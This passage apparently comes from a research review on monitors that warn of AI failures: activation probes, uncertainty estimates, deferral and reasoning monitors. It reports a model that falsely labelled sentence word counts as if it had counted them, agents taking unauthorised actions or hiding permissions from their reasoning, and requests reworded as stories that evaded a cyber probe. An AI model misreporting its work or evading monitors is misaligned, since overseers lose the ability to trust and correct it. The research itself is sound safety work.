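The length rule raises an alarm when a response reaches the token limit. Every loop runs to the limit and almost no healthy response does, so the rule scores almost perfectly, as the clock did in the robot studies. But it can never give early warning, because the loop has used all its tokens by the time the alarm goes off. Even random alarms score 0.890, because a longer response gives them more chances to go off.

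The study also tested five simple formulas that need no training. Some count repeated words and others measure how confident the model is in each token. The best formula gave an alarm before the onset in 30 percent of the loops it detected on Apertus, 36 percent on Llama and 20 percent on Mistral, compared with 25, 34 and 17 percent for random alarms. The formulas give little early warning because words start to repeat only after the first cycle is complete, and the model's confidence rises only once it is copying that cycle. The activations on Apertus and Llama must therefore contain information that these formulas don't capture.

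The choice of layer matters much more for warning than for detection. On Apertus, AUROC stayed above 0.96 at every layer, but the best layer flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens before a loop began as the worst layer did. A team that picked its probe by AUROC could easily choose one that gives advance warning of few loops, even if it detects them all.

Adapting a probe means also training small additions to the layers below it. This requires a second pass through those layers, because the model that writes the response has to stay unchanged. On Apertus at the same layer, adaptation raised the share of flagged tokens just before the onset from 19 to 52 percent. The share of loops with an early alarm rose only from 66 to 70 percent, because most of the extra flags fell in responses that already had an early alarm. For an operator who acts on the first alarm, the unadapted probe provides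 most of the benefit.

These lead times depend on defining a loop's onset as the first token of its first cycle, when no reader could yet tell that the text would repeat. A later definition would lengthen every lead. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after a healthy response would have ended, so the probes may rely partly on response length. Because only about 3 percent of Apertus's responses looped, most alarms on that model would be false even at a 5 percent false alarm rate.

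The most serious problem was that alarms usually came late on new kinds of prompts. On competitive programming and medical questions, which the training data did not include, the ordinary probes for Llama and Mistral still detected almost every loop. But only 20 percent of first alarms for Llama and 12 percent for Mistral came before the loop began. False alarms fell below 1 percent, so an operator who watched only the detection and false alarm rates would think the monitor still worked well.

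An alarm can come much earlier if the operator tolerates more false ones. De Negri and colleagues cite work by Duan and colleagues on loops in reasoning models, where lead times were 1,306 to 1,872 tokens and false alarm rates were 24 to 34 percent.

### Failed agent runs

Unlike a loop, which has a visible start, an agent's failure may have no single moment when things go wrong, so studies of agents tend to predict the final outcome. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict failed runs by three small models in two text environments. In TextCraft the agent crafts items from recipes, and in WebShop it searches for a product and buys it. Each combination of model and environment had 800 runs. In each round, the probe read the activations at the last token of the agent's action to predict whether the agent would succeed or fail at the task.

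After one round, probe AUROC on TextCraft was 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. On WebShop, AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 at the start to 0.90 by round three. The WebShop probe for Llama-3.2-3B was close to chance early on and became informative only after round two.

The team used the probes to stop runs that looked likely to fail, with a gate at each of the first six rounds. A run that would succeed has to pass every gate, so false alarms add up. If two gates each spare 98 percent of successful runs, together they spare 98 percent if they stop the same successful runs, but only 96 percent if they stop different ones. To limit the total, the team tried 46,656 combinations of strictness settings for the six gates and chose the one that saved the most computation while sparing the required share of successful runs.

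When the target was to let 90 percent of successful runs continue (a false alarm rate of 10 percent per run), the gates saved 25 to 60 percent of generated tokens. At a 95 percent target, they saved at most 45 percent. Probes did better than a predictor built on outside signals such as token counts and error messages. The gap was largest on WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B at the 95 percent target, where the probe saved 42 percent of tokens and the predictor using outside signals saved 10 percent.

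These targets are averages from tests, and guaranteeing them requires fresh data. If the gates stop none of n successful runs in a new sample, the operator can be 95 percent confident that they spare at least this share:

**guaranteed share = 0.05^(1/n)**

Guaranteeing that a gate spares 90 percent of successful runs therefore takes a sample of at least 29 successful runs, while 98 percent takes 149 and 99 percent takes 299. These minimums assume that the gate stops none of the runs in the sample, but gates that save computation will usually stop some. If a gate spared 92 percent of the sample, guaranteeing 90 percent would take roughly 500 successful runs.

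The previous section's objection about task difficulty fully applies here, because Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' activation probes performed close to chance when comparing runs of the same task.

Ruan and colleagues kept all runs of a task on the same side of every split, so they tested each probe only on tasks absent from its training data. This grouping prevents a probe from memorising which tasks fail, but the probe could still learn general signs of a hard task, such as a recipe with many steps, and give every attempt at it a high score. The AUROC mostly compares runs of different tasks. TextCraft had 100 tasks with eight runs each, so if all tasks were equally hard, only 1 percent of the pairs would compare two runs of the same task.

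Grouping by task therefore does not answer the objection. The rise from 0.59 to 0.90 on WebShop supports the probes, because a probe that relied only on the wording of the task should have done well from the start. But the search results from the first rounds also reveal how hard the task is, and easy runs may finish early and drop out. A within-task AUROC would settle the question, and four or eight runs per task are enough to compute one, though the token savings are real whatever the result.

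### Alarms just before an action

A probe can also check a single decision before the agent carries it out. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram's *The Agent Knew* (2026) describes probes that forecast whether an agent will take an action it has no permission for. Their AUROC was 0.58 right after the agent had read the decisive fact, and 0.94 once it had finished reasoning and was about to write the command. At that later point, the probes flagged 84 to 98 percent of violations, but also flagged 7 to 14 percent of authorised critical actions. The violations were unsafe actions in tests, and the study did not measure harm.

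A monitor that read the agent's written reasoning did about as well as the probes at the moment of decision, so the activations added little. They were more useful when the agent was told to leave permissions out of its reasoning. The probes then scored 0.88 and the text monitor 0.65. An alarm at this stage is early enough to trigger an automatic block.

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Laundering*, tested such a block on decision models, which choose an agent's next step from a fixed list. Sometimes an action fails unnoticed and the agent's log records it as a success. When this happened, the decision models still stopped, moved on or bought, as if the action had worked, in 53 to 100 percent of cases. Yet a probe on their middle layers could distinguish failed actions from successful ones with an AUROC between 0.77 and 1.00. A classifier using only the text did equally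 well in some of these settings, but on phone screens its AUROC was 0.59, compared with at least 0.77 for the probes.

Letting the probe veto these decisions slowed the model by at most 2 percent. In live tests with injected failures, task success rose from 42.5 to 61.2 percent in a simulated household and from 8.5 to 13.5 percent in WebShop. Random vetoes at a similar rate also raised household success, to 58.2 percent, because most of the vetoed steps had failed and retrying was usually right. In WebShop, random vetoes made results worse, so the probe's choice of which purchases to stop mattered.

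### Harmful requests and harmful replies

A probe that detects a dangerous request can raise an alarm before the model starts its reply. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, such as requests for medical advice, where a mistake could cause serious harm. The probe flags risky situations rather than failures, and most of these conversations may end well. Its mean AUROC across six outside datasets was above 0.91. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent per conversation, though, it caught 43 percent of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55 percent for the best language model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues recommend using the probe as a first filter that sends uncertain cases to a check that uses more compute.

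Gao's *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports the same gap between AUROC and useful alarms. Monitors with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 detected only 64 and 72 percent of cases when the false alarm rate was limited to 5 percent. A web agent benchmark had only 23 healthy cases for calibration, too few for Gao's procedure to set a threshold. Even a monitor with no false alarms in those 23 cases could have a false alarm rate as high as 12 percent, above the 10 percent limit.

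Gemini now runs probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed them. The probes read only the user's input, so they can flag a request before the model produces any output. Anthropic and OpenAI have described similar probes. Because probes used alone tend to be less accurate than language model classifiers, developers often combine the two. In the Gemini tests, passing 8 percent of cases to a language model gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide.

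The probe from Alfano and colleagues reads every token of both the request and the reply in a model called Beam, so it can flag a harmful request, stop flagging if the model refuses, and flag again if the model later begins to help. By holding each token until it has a score, the server can stop harmful text before the user receives it, even if the probe flags that text only as the model writes it.

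The team replayed attacks that had got past Beam's existing safeguards. The probe cut the share of all attempts that succeeded without raising an alarm by the end of the reply from 8.27 to 0.56 percent, and most alarms came before the answer began. But the attacker had not tried to fool the probe, and one who did might succeed more often.

| Monitor | What it flags | When it can fire | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
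|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | High-stakes conversations | Before the reply, if the user's message shows the risk | 43% | 1% of low-stakes conversations |
| Kramár and colleagues | Requests for help with cyberattacks | Before the reply | 91% of short requests, 74% of attacks spread over several messages | 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, 6.7% of harmless security questions |
| Alfano and colleagues | Harmful cyber requests and replies | During the request or the reply | 93% of harmful passages | 5.4% of harmless test conversations, 0.6% of harmless coding sessions |
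| *The Agent Knew* | Unauthorised actions | After the reasoning, before the action | 84–98% | 7–14% of authorised critical actions |

None of these studies measured harm to anyone. Their false alarm rates come from recorded data, though some of it is close to real use. Kramár and colleagues tested on Gemini traffic with personal details removed, and about half of Alfano and colleagues' test conversations came from deployment. The false alarm rate also depends heavily on who is using the system. In Alfano and colleagues' tests, the same thresholds flagged nearly ten times as many conversations in a set full of security work as in ordinary coding sessions. A company whose customers are security professionals should expect a rate closer to the higher one.

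Probes for deception and invented facts often fire only after the error has begun. According to De Negri and colleagues, the deception probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues classify whole responses, so we cannot tell from their scores whether an alarm would come before the false statement. Obeso and colleagues' probes flag invented names and other entities as the model writes them. Itkin's fastest hallucination detector also fired after the hallucination began. Ashok and May predict some failures from the prompt alone, before the reply starts, including compliance with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. But they make only one prediction per prompt, so it cannot indicate where in the reply the failure will begin.

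### Unfamiliar data and confident errors

Simple probes can fail on long prompts. In the Gemini tests, a probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99 percent of attacks hidden in very long prompts. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01 percent of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly changes the average. Using the single highest score solves that problem, but then any harmless token can set off a false alarm, and one such probe flagged 82 percent of long harmless prompts.

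Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise that averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3 percent of the long attacks and flagged 1.2 percent of long harmless prompts. Attackers who rewrote their requests as stories still got past it 42 percent of the time.

Single words can mislead a probe as well. McKenzie and colleagues wrote test prompts by hand and found that their probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes. Without the word "emergency", the rating dropped. The probe could also miss a request about "responsible money laundering" because of its ethical-sounding language. Adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would run noticeably improved its accuracy.

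When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues trained their veto on artificially constructed examples and then used it in a live shopping agent, it blocked 95 percent of purchases. Task success fell to 2.5 percent, compared with 8.5 percent with no monitor. When they used 480 examples recorded from the agent itself, the same method was an improvement.

Confident errors are the most worrying failures for an early warning system to miss. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers that two sizes of the Qwen3 model gave to hard mathematics problems. They restarted the model many times from points along each solution to find the step after which it could almost never recover. They then trained a probe to predict whether the final answer was right.

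The probe had an overall AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model rechecked its work, scored 0.77 to 0.78. Among the larger model's wrong solutions, the probe rated the answer as probably correct in 81 percent of those ruined by a single step, compared with 47 percent of those that had stayed recoverable throughout. These scores come from the end of the reasoning, long after the mistake, so the probe failed even as a lagging indicator.

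Finding the failing step was harder still. In all ten runs, a probe trained specifically to locate it in the smaller model's solutions did no better than a rule based only on solution length. The larger model's probe gave lower ratings at the failing step than at other steps in similar positions, so the activations may contain some trace of the error. A differently trained probe on the same activations also gave lower scores to solutions ruined by one step than to those that stayed recoverable, the opposite of the first probe's pattern. The training method therefore seems to explain at least part of the problem.

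### An alarm that comes with the failure

Some probes are coincident indicators, the economists' term for a series that turns at the same time as the economy. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) monitored models during additional training on narrow sets of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice. This training can make a model give dangerous answers on unrelated subjects, a problem known as emergent misalignment.

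The team first identified seven directions in the activations, each corresponding to a trait such as honesty, harmlessness or power-seeking. They computed each direction by subtracting the average activations under instructions that discouraged the trait from those under instructions that encouraged it. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its activations had moved in each direction. A regression converted these seven measurements into a predicted share of misaligned answers, and a prediction above 6 percent triggered an alarm.

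The detector was very accurate, with an AUROC of 0.989 across 468 checkpoints, or saved states of the models. It missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones, a false alarm rate of 2.0 percent per checkpoint.

The alarm did less well as an early warning. It came before the share of misaligned answers crossed 6 percent in four of the 24 training runs that turned dangerous, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in the other four. The median lead time was zero steps and the mean was 0.4. Checkpoints were ten steps apart, so the study could not detect a shorter lead or delay.

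The event here was a rise in misaligned answers to test questions. Users could be harmed only after the model's release, so a developer who checks the alarm before then still has time to act. Running the monitor at each checkpoint also takes fewer resources than a full test of the model's behaviour, and the developer can use it to decide when such a test is worthwhile.

The monitor works best on training runs like those used to calibrate it. When the team updated all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, it missed about 22 percent of dangerous checkpoints. It failed to detect misalignment in models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibrating it did not make it reliable.

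## Do uncertainty estimates rise before an error?

When a model makes a single decision, such as classifying an image, an uncertainty estimate is ready before anyone uses the output. In three recent studies, sending about the least certain fifth of cases to a person would have caught 59 to 72 percent of the errors. Uncertainty gives much less warning for agents that work through dozens of steps, because it is only weakly related to the outcome until they have almost finished. Uncertainty estimates can also be low when a model is wrong, especially on data that differ from its training data.

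### What the estimates measure

Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens:

**H = −Σ p ln p**

Here p is the probability of each candidate. If the refund agent gives "approve" 70 percent, "deny" 20 percent and "escalate" 10 percent, the entropy is 0.80. If the probabilities are 98, 1 and 1 percent, the entropy is 0.11.

Perplexity uses only the probabilities of the n tokens that the model actually wrote:

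**perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p)**

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 have a perplexity of 1.41. If the model were certain of every token, the perplexity would be 1. Both measures also reflect uncertainty about wording, which may be unrelated to whether the answer is right.

Stated confidence is a number from 0 to 100 that the model writes when the operator asks how likely its answer is to be right. Consistency measures, such as entropy, compare repeated answers to the same question. For eight responses, the entropy is 0 if all agree, and 0.90 nats if they split five, two and one among three different answers.

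| Estimate | Extra cost | When it becomes available |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, perplexity | Almost none, but the operator needs the token probabilities | At every token |
| Stated confidence | A few tokens per step, or a separate model call | Whenever the operator asks |
| Consistency | Eight answers cost eight times as much as one | Once all the answers are finished |

Consistency measures can't provide a warning in the middle of a run, and an agent that issues payments can't safely repeat its task eight times. Sampling answers partway through partly avoids these problems for a model that only reasons. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) describes cutting the reasoning off at several points, telling the model to answer immediately, and sampling eight answers each time. The entropy of those answers fell along similar curves across models and difficulty levels, and ended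 up low whether the final answer was right or wrong.

### Long research tasks

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tracked these estimates through long runs. Five open-weight models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, searched the web and read pages to answer 646 hard research questions from three benchmarks (BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and Humanity's Last Exam). Each model attempted every question eight times, with at most 80 tool calls per attempt. The study counted a wrong final answer as a failure and did not measure harm.

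At the end of a run, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any of the four estimates based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60, and at 90 percent of the run all five were still below 0.70.

The same gap appears when an operator uses stated confidence to trigger an alarm. The false alarm rates below are approximate because they are calculated from the other figures and an average failure rate of 62 percent.

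| Point in the run | Alarm if confidence is below | Detection rate | Precision | False alarm rate per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80 | 62% | 68% | 48% |
| Halfway | 90 | 96% | 64% | 88% |
| End | 80 | 46% | 95% | 4% |
| End | 90 | 76% | 88% | 17% |

Combining signals hardly helped. The team tried six ways of summarising stated confidence over time. At the halfway point, the best was the lowest confidence stated so far, which raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.62. Classifiers trained on all five estimates did not beat stated confidence alone at any point.

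Two earlier cautions apply to these figures: the AUROC compares runs on different questions, and an operator can't know when a run is halfway through. The main prompt also asked how likely each step was to turn up useful information, not whether the final answer would be right. When the team asked one model about the final answer on two of the benchmarks, its confidence was still a weak predictor early on and a much better one at the end.

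### Agents that change direction

Agents often abandon one line of search and start another, and Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to this path switching. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s.

| Step | Stated confidence | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | Searches for headmasters who became ambassadors |
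| 2 | 65 | Repeats the search in other words |
| 3 | 60 | Switches to headmasters whose student won a Nobel Prize |
| 4 | 55 | Switches again, combining the laureate, the headmaster and the ambassador |
| 5 | 85 | Reads the Wikipedia page on Francis L. Bartels |
| 6 | 90 | Searches for Nobel laureates from Bartels's school |
| 7 | 95 | Confirms the answer, which is correct |

An alarm set to go off when confidence fell below 60 would have stopped this run at step 4, just as the agent made the search that led to the right man. The low confidence was reasonable for the first searches but irrelevant to the outcome, because the agent dropped them. Agents are also sometimes confident in a promising search that doesn't lead to the answer.

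Changes of approach occurred in 87 percent of runs on BrowseComp, with an average of 8.5 per run, and in 37 percent on Humanity's Last Exam. These are undercounts, because the team searched for phrases such as "let me try a different approach", which caught about three-quarters of the changes that human annotators marked. The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 before the last change and reached 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it.

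Path switching would also explain why combining signals didn't help, since every estimate describes the agent's current path. But the last switch can be identified only after the run ends, and the steps after it are also the closest to the end, when the agent has gathered the most evidence. That extra evidence, rather than the end of switching, could be why confidence became more predictive after the last switch. The study doesn't separate these two explanations, but task difficulty is an unlikely one, because the improvement appeared on easy, medium and hard questions alike.

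If path switching is the cause, uncertainty should predict failure earlier in tasks where changing direction is difficult. A command that alters a file has lasting effects, unlike a web search. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, only half the runs contained a switch, and uncertainty halfway through a run predicted failure with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 for three of the models.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found much less warning on 100 harder coding tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and a second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success from each partial run. The estimates had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.64 at every checkpoint. Claude's average estimate fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three-quarters, with almost equal drops for successes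 and failures. An alarm triggered by estimates below 50 percent would therefore have gone off in most successful runs.

### Earlier signals in mathematical reasoning

Models that solve maths problems without tools seem to show the opposite pattern. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) interrupted solutions between steps, made the model answer, and recorded the average probability of the answer's tokens. Early confidence separated right from wrong solutions better than late confidence, because the model grew more confident even when it was wrong. *ERR+* (2026) reports that token entropy fell in correct solutions and stayed high in incorrect ones. But both comparisons mix different problems, so easy problems could account for some of the early confidence.

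In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) compared solutions to the same problem and found little signal of error left in token confidence. The study sampled 16 solutions to each of 500 problems from a small reasoning model and tested DeepConf, a published method for dropping bad solutions. DeepConf averages token confidence over a moving window of 2,048 tokens and scores each solution by its lowest average.

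| Score | AUROC within a problem, MATH500 | AUROC within a problem, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shorter solution ranks higher | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Token confidence drifts slowly up and down, so a longer solution has more chances to reach a low point. Wrong solutions tend to be longer, which is why the lowest average confidence looks like a sign of error. Mallappa also tried stopping unfinished solutions by running CUSUM, the change detector described earlier, on their confidence. This was no better than sampling fewer solutions for the same compute.

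### Restart at the end or intervene midway?

Li and colleagues next compared two ways of acting on stated confidence. With AUQ, the agent pauses to reflect and replan whenever its confidence drops below 80 during a run. With BrowseConf-Neg, the agent finishes the run first. If its final confidence is below 90, it is told that its answer was probably wrong and starts again, for up to ten attempts in total. Restarting gave higher accuracy than pausing to replan, for a similar number of steps, in all six combinations of two models and three benchmarks. Accuracy also kept rising with each extra attempt.

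The two methods differ in more than timing, since the restarted agent also learns which answer to avoid. But *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) provides separate evidence that intervening midway can do damage. Its tests used AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps. Fourteen uncertainty estimates, summarised over completed runs, identified failures with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73. Steering a successful run at a random step lowered its score by an average of up to 0.14 for one model and 0.32 for the other.

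Checking confidence only at the end of a run suits research, where a wrong answer has no effect until somebody uses it. Low confidence at that point can't save the run, but it can still stop the answer from going out. For the refund agent, it may come after the payment. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, says the central difficulty is that agents make confident, irreversible mistakes early, before a check of the whole system can catch them.

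### Better calibration and trained predictors

Correcting a model's calibration would not give a better or earlier warning of failure. A model is calibrated if, for example, it succeeds in 70 percent of the runs to which it gives a 70 percent chance of success. The research agents were far from calibrated. Halfway through their runs, they had an average confidence of 77 percent but a success rate of 31 percent. If a correction turns every 90 into a 50 and every 80 into a 30, the runs stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change and a suitably adjusted threshold flags the same runs.

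More capable models were not reliably better at early warning. Kimi K2.6, the largest of the five, had the highest success rate and the highest halfway AUROC (0.67). DeepSeek-V3.2 had the second-highest success rate but the lowest halfway AUROC (0.56).

Training a model to predict the outcome is more promising, because it can change the order of the runs. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded an agent at each step according to how well its stated confidence c matched the eventual outcome Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

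**reward = 1 − (c − Y)²**

If a run fails, an agent that stated an 80 percent chance of success earns a reward of 0.36, while one that stated 20 percent earns 0.96. After training in ALFWorld, a simulated household, the agent's AUROC at the first step rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, depending on the variant of the reward. AUROC stayed at chance between attempts at the same task, so the agent had learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts would fail.

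Its calibration improved at the same time. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, largely because the agent had learned to state low confidence at nearly every step and only 6 percent of steps belonged to successful runs.

The result was different in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, where training raised within-task AUROC by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three. The gain disappeared over the full run. This is a real early signal within a task, but it comes from one training run of one small model, and the margin of error for the first-step gain is 0.11 to 0.43.

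A separate monitor can also learn to detect failing runs. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to detect them from the coding task and the agent's last eight steps. The monitor raises no alarms during the first 20 steps because earlier alarms were too noisy. The table shows its detection rates on runs by Qwen3.6-27B, where a failure is an unsolved coding task.

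| Monitor | Detection rate at 5% false alarms per successful run | Detection rate at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained monitor | 30.5% | 68.3% |
| AgentStop (token probabilities, token counts and repeated steps) | 21.0% | 54.5% |
| Step count only | 19.8% | 50.9% |

The trained monitor clearly did best. AgentStop, the only method that used the agent's own uncertainty, barely beat a step counter. It also can't run on most commercial models because their providers hide the token probabilities. The trained monitor uses only text. On Gemini 3 Flash, it caught 22.7 percent of failures at the 5 percent setting, compared with 17.8 percent for the step counter.

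Li and colleagues got a similar result when they asked another model, GLM-5.1, to look for repeated failed searches in unfinished BrowseComp runs. Halfway through the runs, its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's stated confidence. Neither Li and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues measured AUROC within tasks, although Wang and colleagues included pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task in training. Repeated failed searches may only indicate that a question is hard, which is the problem Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found in other monitors.

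### Deferring single decisions

A system that classifies an input or answers in one turn has no later steps in which to change direction. Its uncertainty estimate arrives with the output, so an operator can hold back uncertain outputs for a person to check. Researchers call this deferral or selective prediction.

*Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system* evaluates a system that reads eye scans to judge whether a patient needs an injection. It tests a rule that defers a scan when the estimated probability that the patient needs an injection is between 20 and 80 percent. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) ranks a language model's answers to 1,218 test prompts by confidence. *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* does the same with a skin lesion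 classifier's predictions. The shares of errors caught and the false alarm rates below are calculated from the counts and accuracies in these studies.

| System | Cases deferred | Errors caught | False alarm rate (correct cases deferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye scans | 22% | 59% | 15% |
| Language model | 20% | 72% | 16% |
| Skin lesions | 10% | 41% | 6% |
| Skin lesions | 20% | 62% | 15% |

Deferring 20 percent of cases at random would catch 20 percent of the errors, so deferring the same share by uncertainty catches roughly three times as many. All three studies counted wrong outputs, not harm to patients or users.

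Whether uncertainty rises before an error depends on how it is estimated. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model checked its own answers to science questions. Of the 80 percent of answers it was most confident in, 27.1 percent were wrong, compared with 36.9 percent when answers were ranked by average token probability instead. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, self-checking did worse than adding up the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. In *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification*, the uncertainty scores of right and wrong predictions overlapped almost completely, so deferring the uncertain cases would have caught few extra errors.

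Deferral also assumes that the person does better than the model. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a study in which clinicians made decisions with an AI system that sometimes withheld its advice. This partly prevented the mistakes that inaccurate advice causes. But clinicians who knew that the system had abstained missed significantly more conditions or treatments that they should have flagged.

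### Confident errors when the data shift

The deferral figures above come from data similar to what the developers had planned for. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers built on 16 image models, using satellite and aerial images with simulated clouds and other disturbances added. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15 percent, but the classifiers' confidence scores stayed so high that nearly all predictions still passed a confidence threshold.

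The models' internal representations may be part of the reason. Cloud shifted these representations less in models trained on satellite images than in models trained on ordinary photographs, but it removed just as much of the information needed for the task. If a representation resembles those a classifier normally receives, the classifier will return its normal level of confidence.

Standard remedies did not solve the problem. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant so that its confidence better matches its accuracy, could not counteract the effect of the shift, and neither could averaging several models. A third method roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) likewise found that temperature scaling improved calibration but not the choice of which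 cases to defer.

The evidence from medical imaging is more mixed. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* reports that, on scans from an outside source, deferring 30 percent of cases cut complete failures from 28.8 percent of all cases to 7.2 percent of those remaining. But 22 of the 35 deferred cases were empty outputs, which a simple check for blank results would also have caught.

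Deferral was much less efficient in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*. After image resolution changed, the system had to defer three-quarters of all cases to raise accuracy from 68 percent to 85 percent on the cases it kept. The deferred cases included about 69 percent of those it had classified correctly.

Models can also agree on a wrong output. *AdaSwitch3D* describes a system that outlined breast tumours on scans from hospitals not in its training data and referred cases to a person when two models disagreed or confidence was low. It often missed severe failures because both models made the same mistake with high confidence. Raising the threshold would not have fixed this, so the study recommends training a monitor to estimate the failure directly.

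## Can a system report its own failure in time?

A language model can also state its doubts, but this is useful as a warning only if it happens early enough. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a model that had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. Before answering, the model noted in its reasoning that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", as if it had counted them. The model admitted that it had missed the word counts only when a follow-up message asked for a report on the answer.

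The reasoning showed doubt before the failure, and the admission came afterwards. An agent that works through many steps can also stop midway and ask a person for help. Such written doubts and requests can be leading indicators of a failed task, while an account given afterwards can only be a lagging one. That account may still come before the harm if the operator holds the result back, as the shop could by delaying its refunds for an hour.

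Asking a model before a run how it would behave gives almost no warning of failure. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' predictions of their own behaviour had a correlation of only 0.04 with what they did in tests, and that the predictions were too low for how often the models would do something harmful. Asking the models to choose which of two situations was more likely to bring out the behaviour raised the correlation to 0.22.

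### Doubts in the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can read it and raise an alarm. To test whether the reasoning reveals what influenced the answer, researchers often add a misleading hint to a question. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that models did not acknowledge the hint in either their reasoning or their answer in 11.8 percent of the cases it had influenced. A monitor that read only the answer would have missed 55.4 percent of the cases in which models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning. So the reasoning is much more informative than the answer, though these tests measured the influence of a hint, not failed tasks or harm.

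How much the reasoning reveals also depends on whether the model needs it to reach a decision. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark, MonitorBench, on which monitors did better when the decisive information shaped the intermediate steps than when it mainly affected the final response. By that logic, a refund agent that miscalculates the return period would be easier to catch than one that approves by default, because approving by default requires no reasoning. In the tests of unauthorised actions described earlier, the reasoning also revealed much less when the agent had instructions to leave permissions out of it.

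Agents also often fail to notice their own mistakes. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, annotators marked the first mistake in agents' runs, and language models checked whether the agent's later reasoning acknowledged it. In 38.5 percent of runs with a mistake, the agent never acknowledged it. Most agents that noticed were reacting to an error message. With nothing visibly broken, an agent caught its own mistake in only about one run in seven.

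Even when an agent notices a mistake, this only weakly predicts the outcome. Software engineering agents overlooked their mistakes in 76 percent of cases but still solved 72 percent of the tasks, because failing tests led them to a fix. Agents operating a computer usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19 percent of the tasks. An operator who stopped every run in which the agent expressed doubt would miss many failures in software engineering, and would often have no better way to continue in computer use.

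### Requests for help

An agent that asks for help normally waits for an answer, which gives its request a big advantage over an alarm from an outside monitor. Even an answer that takes 15 minutes isn't too late if the agent asks before it acts.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive when an agent should ask. If p is the chance that its decision is right, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a mistake. Asking is cheaper when:

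**p < 1 − (cost of asking / cost of a mistake)**

If a wrong refund costs the shop $240 and having a person check costs $6, the agent should send the decision to a person whenever its own choice is less than 97.5 percent likely to be right.

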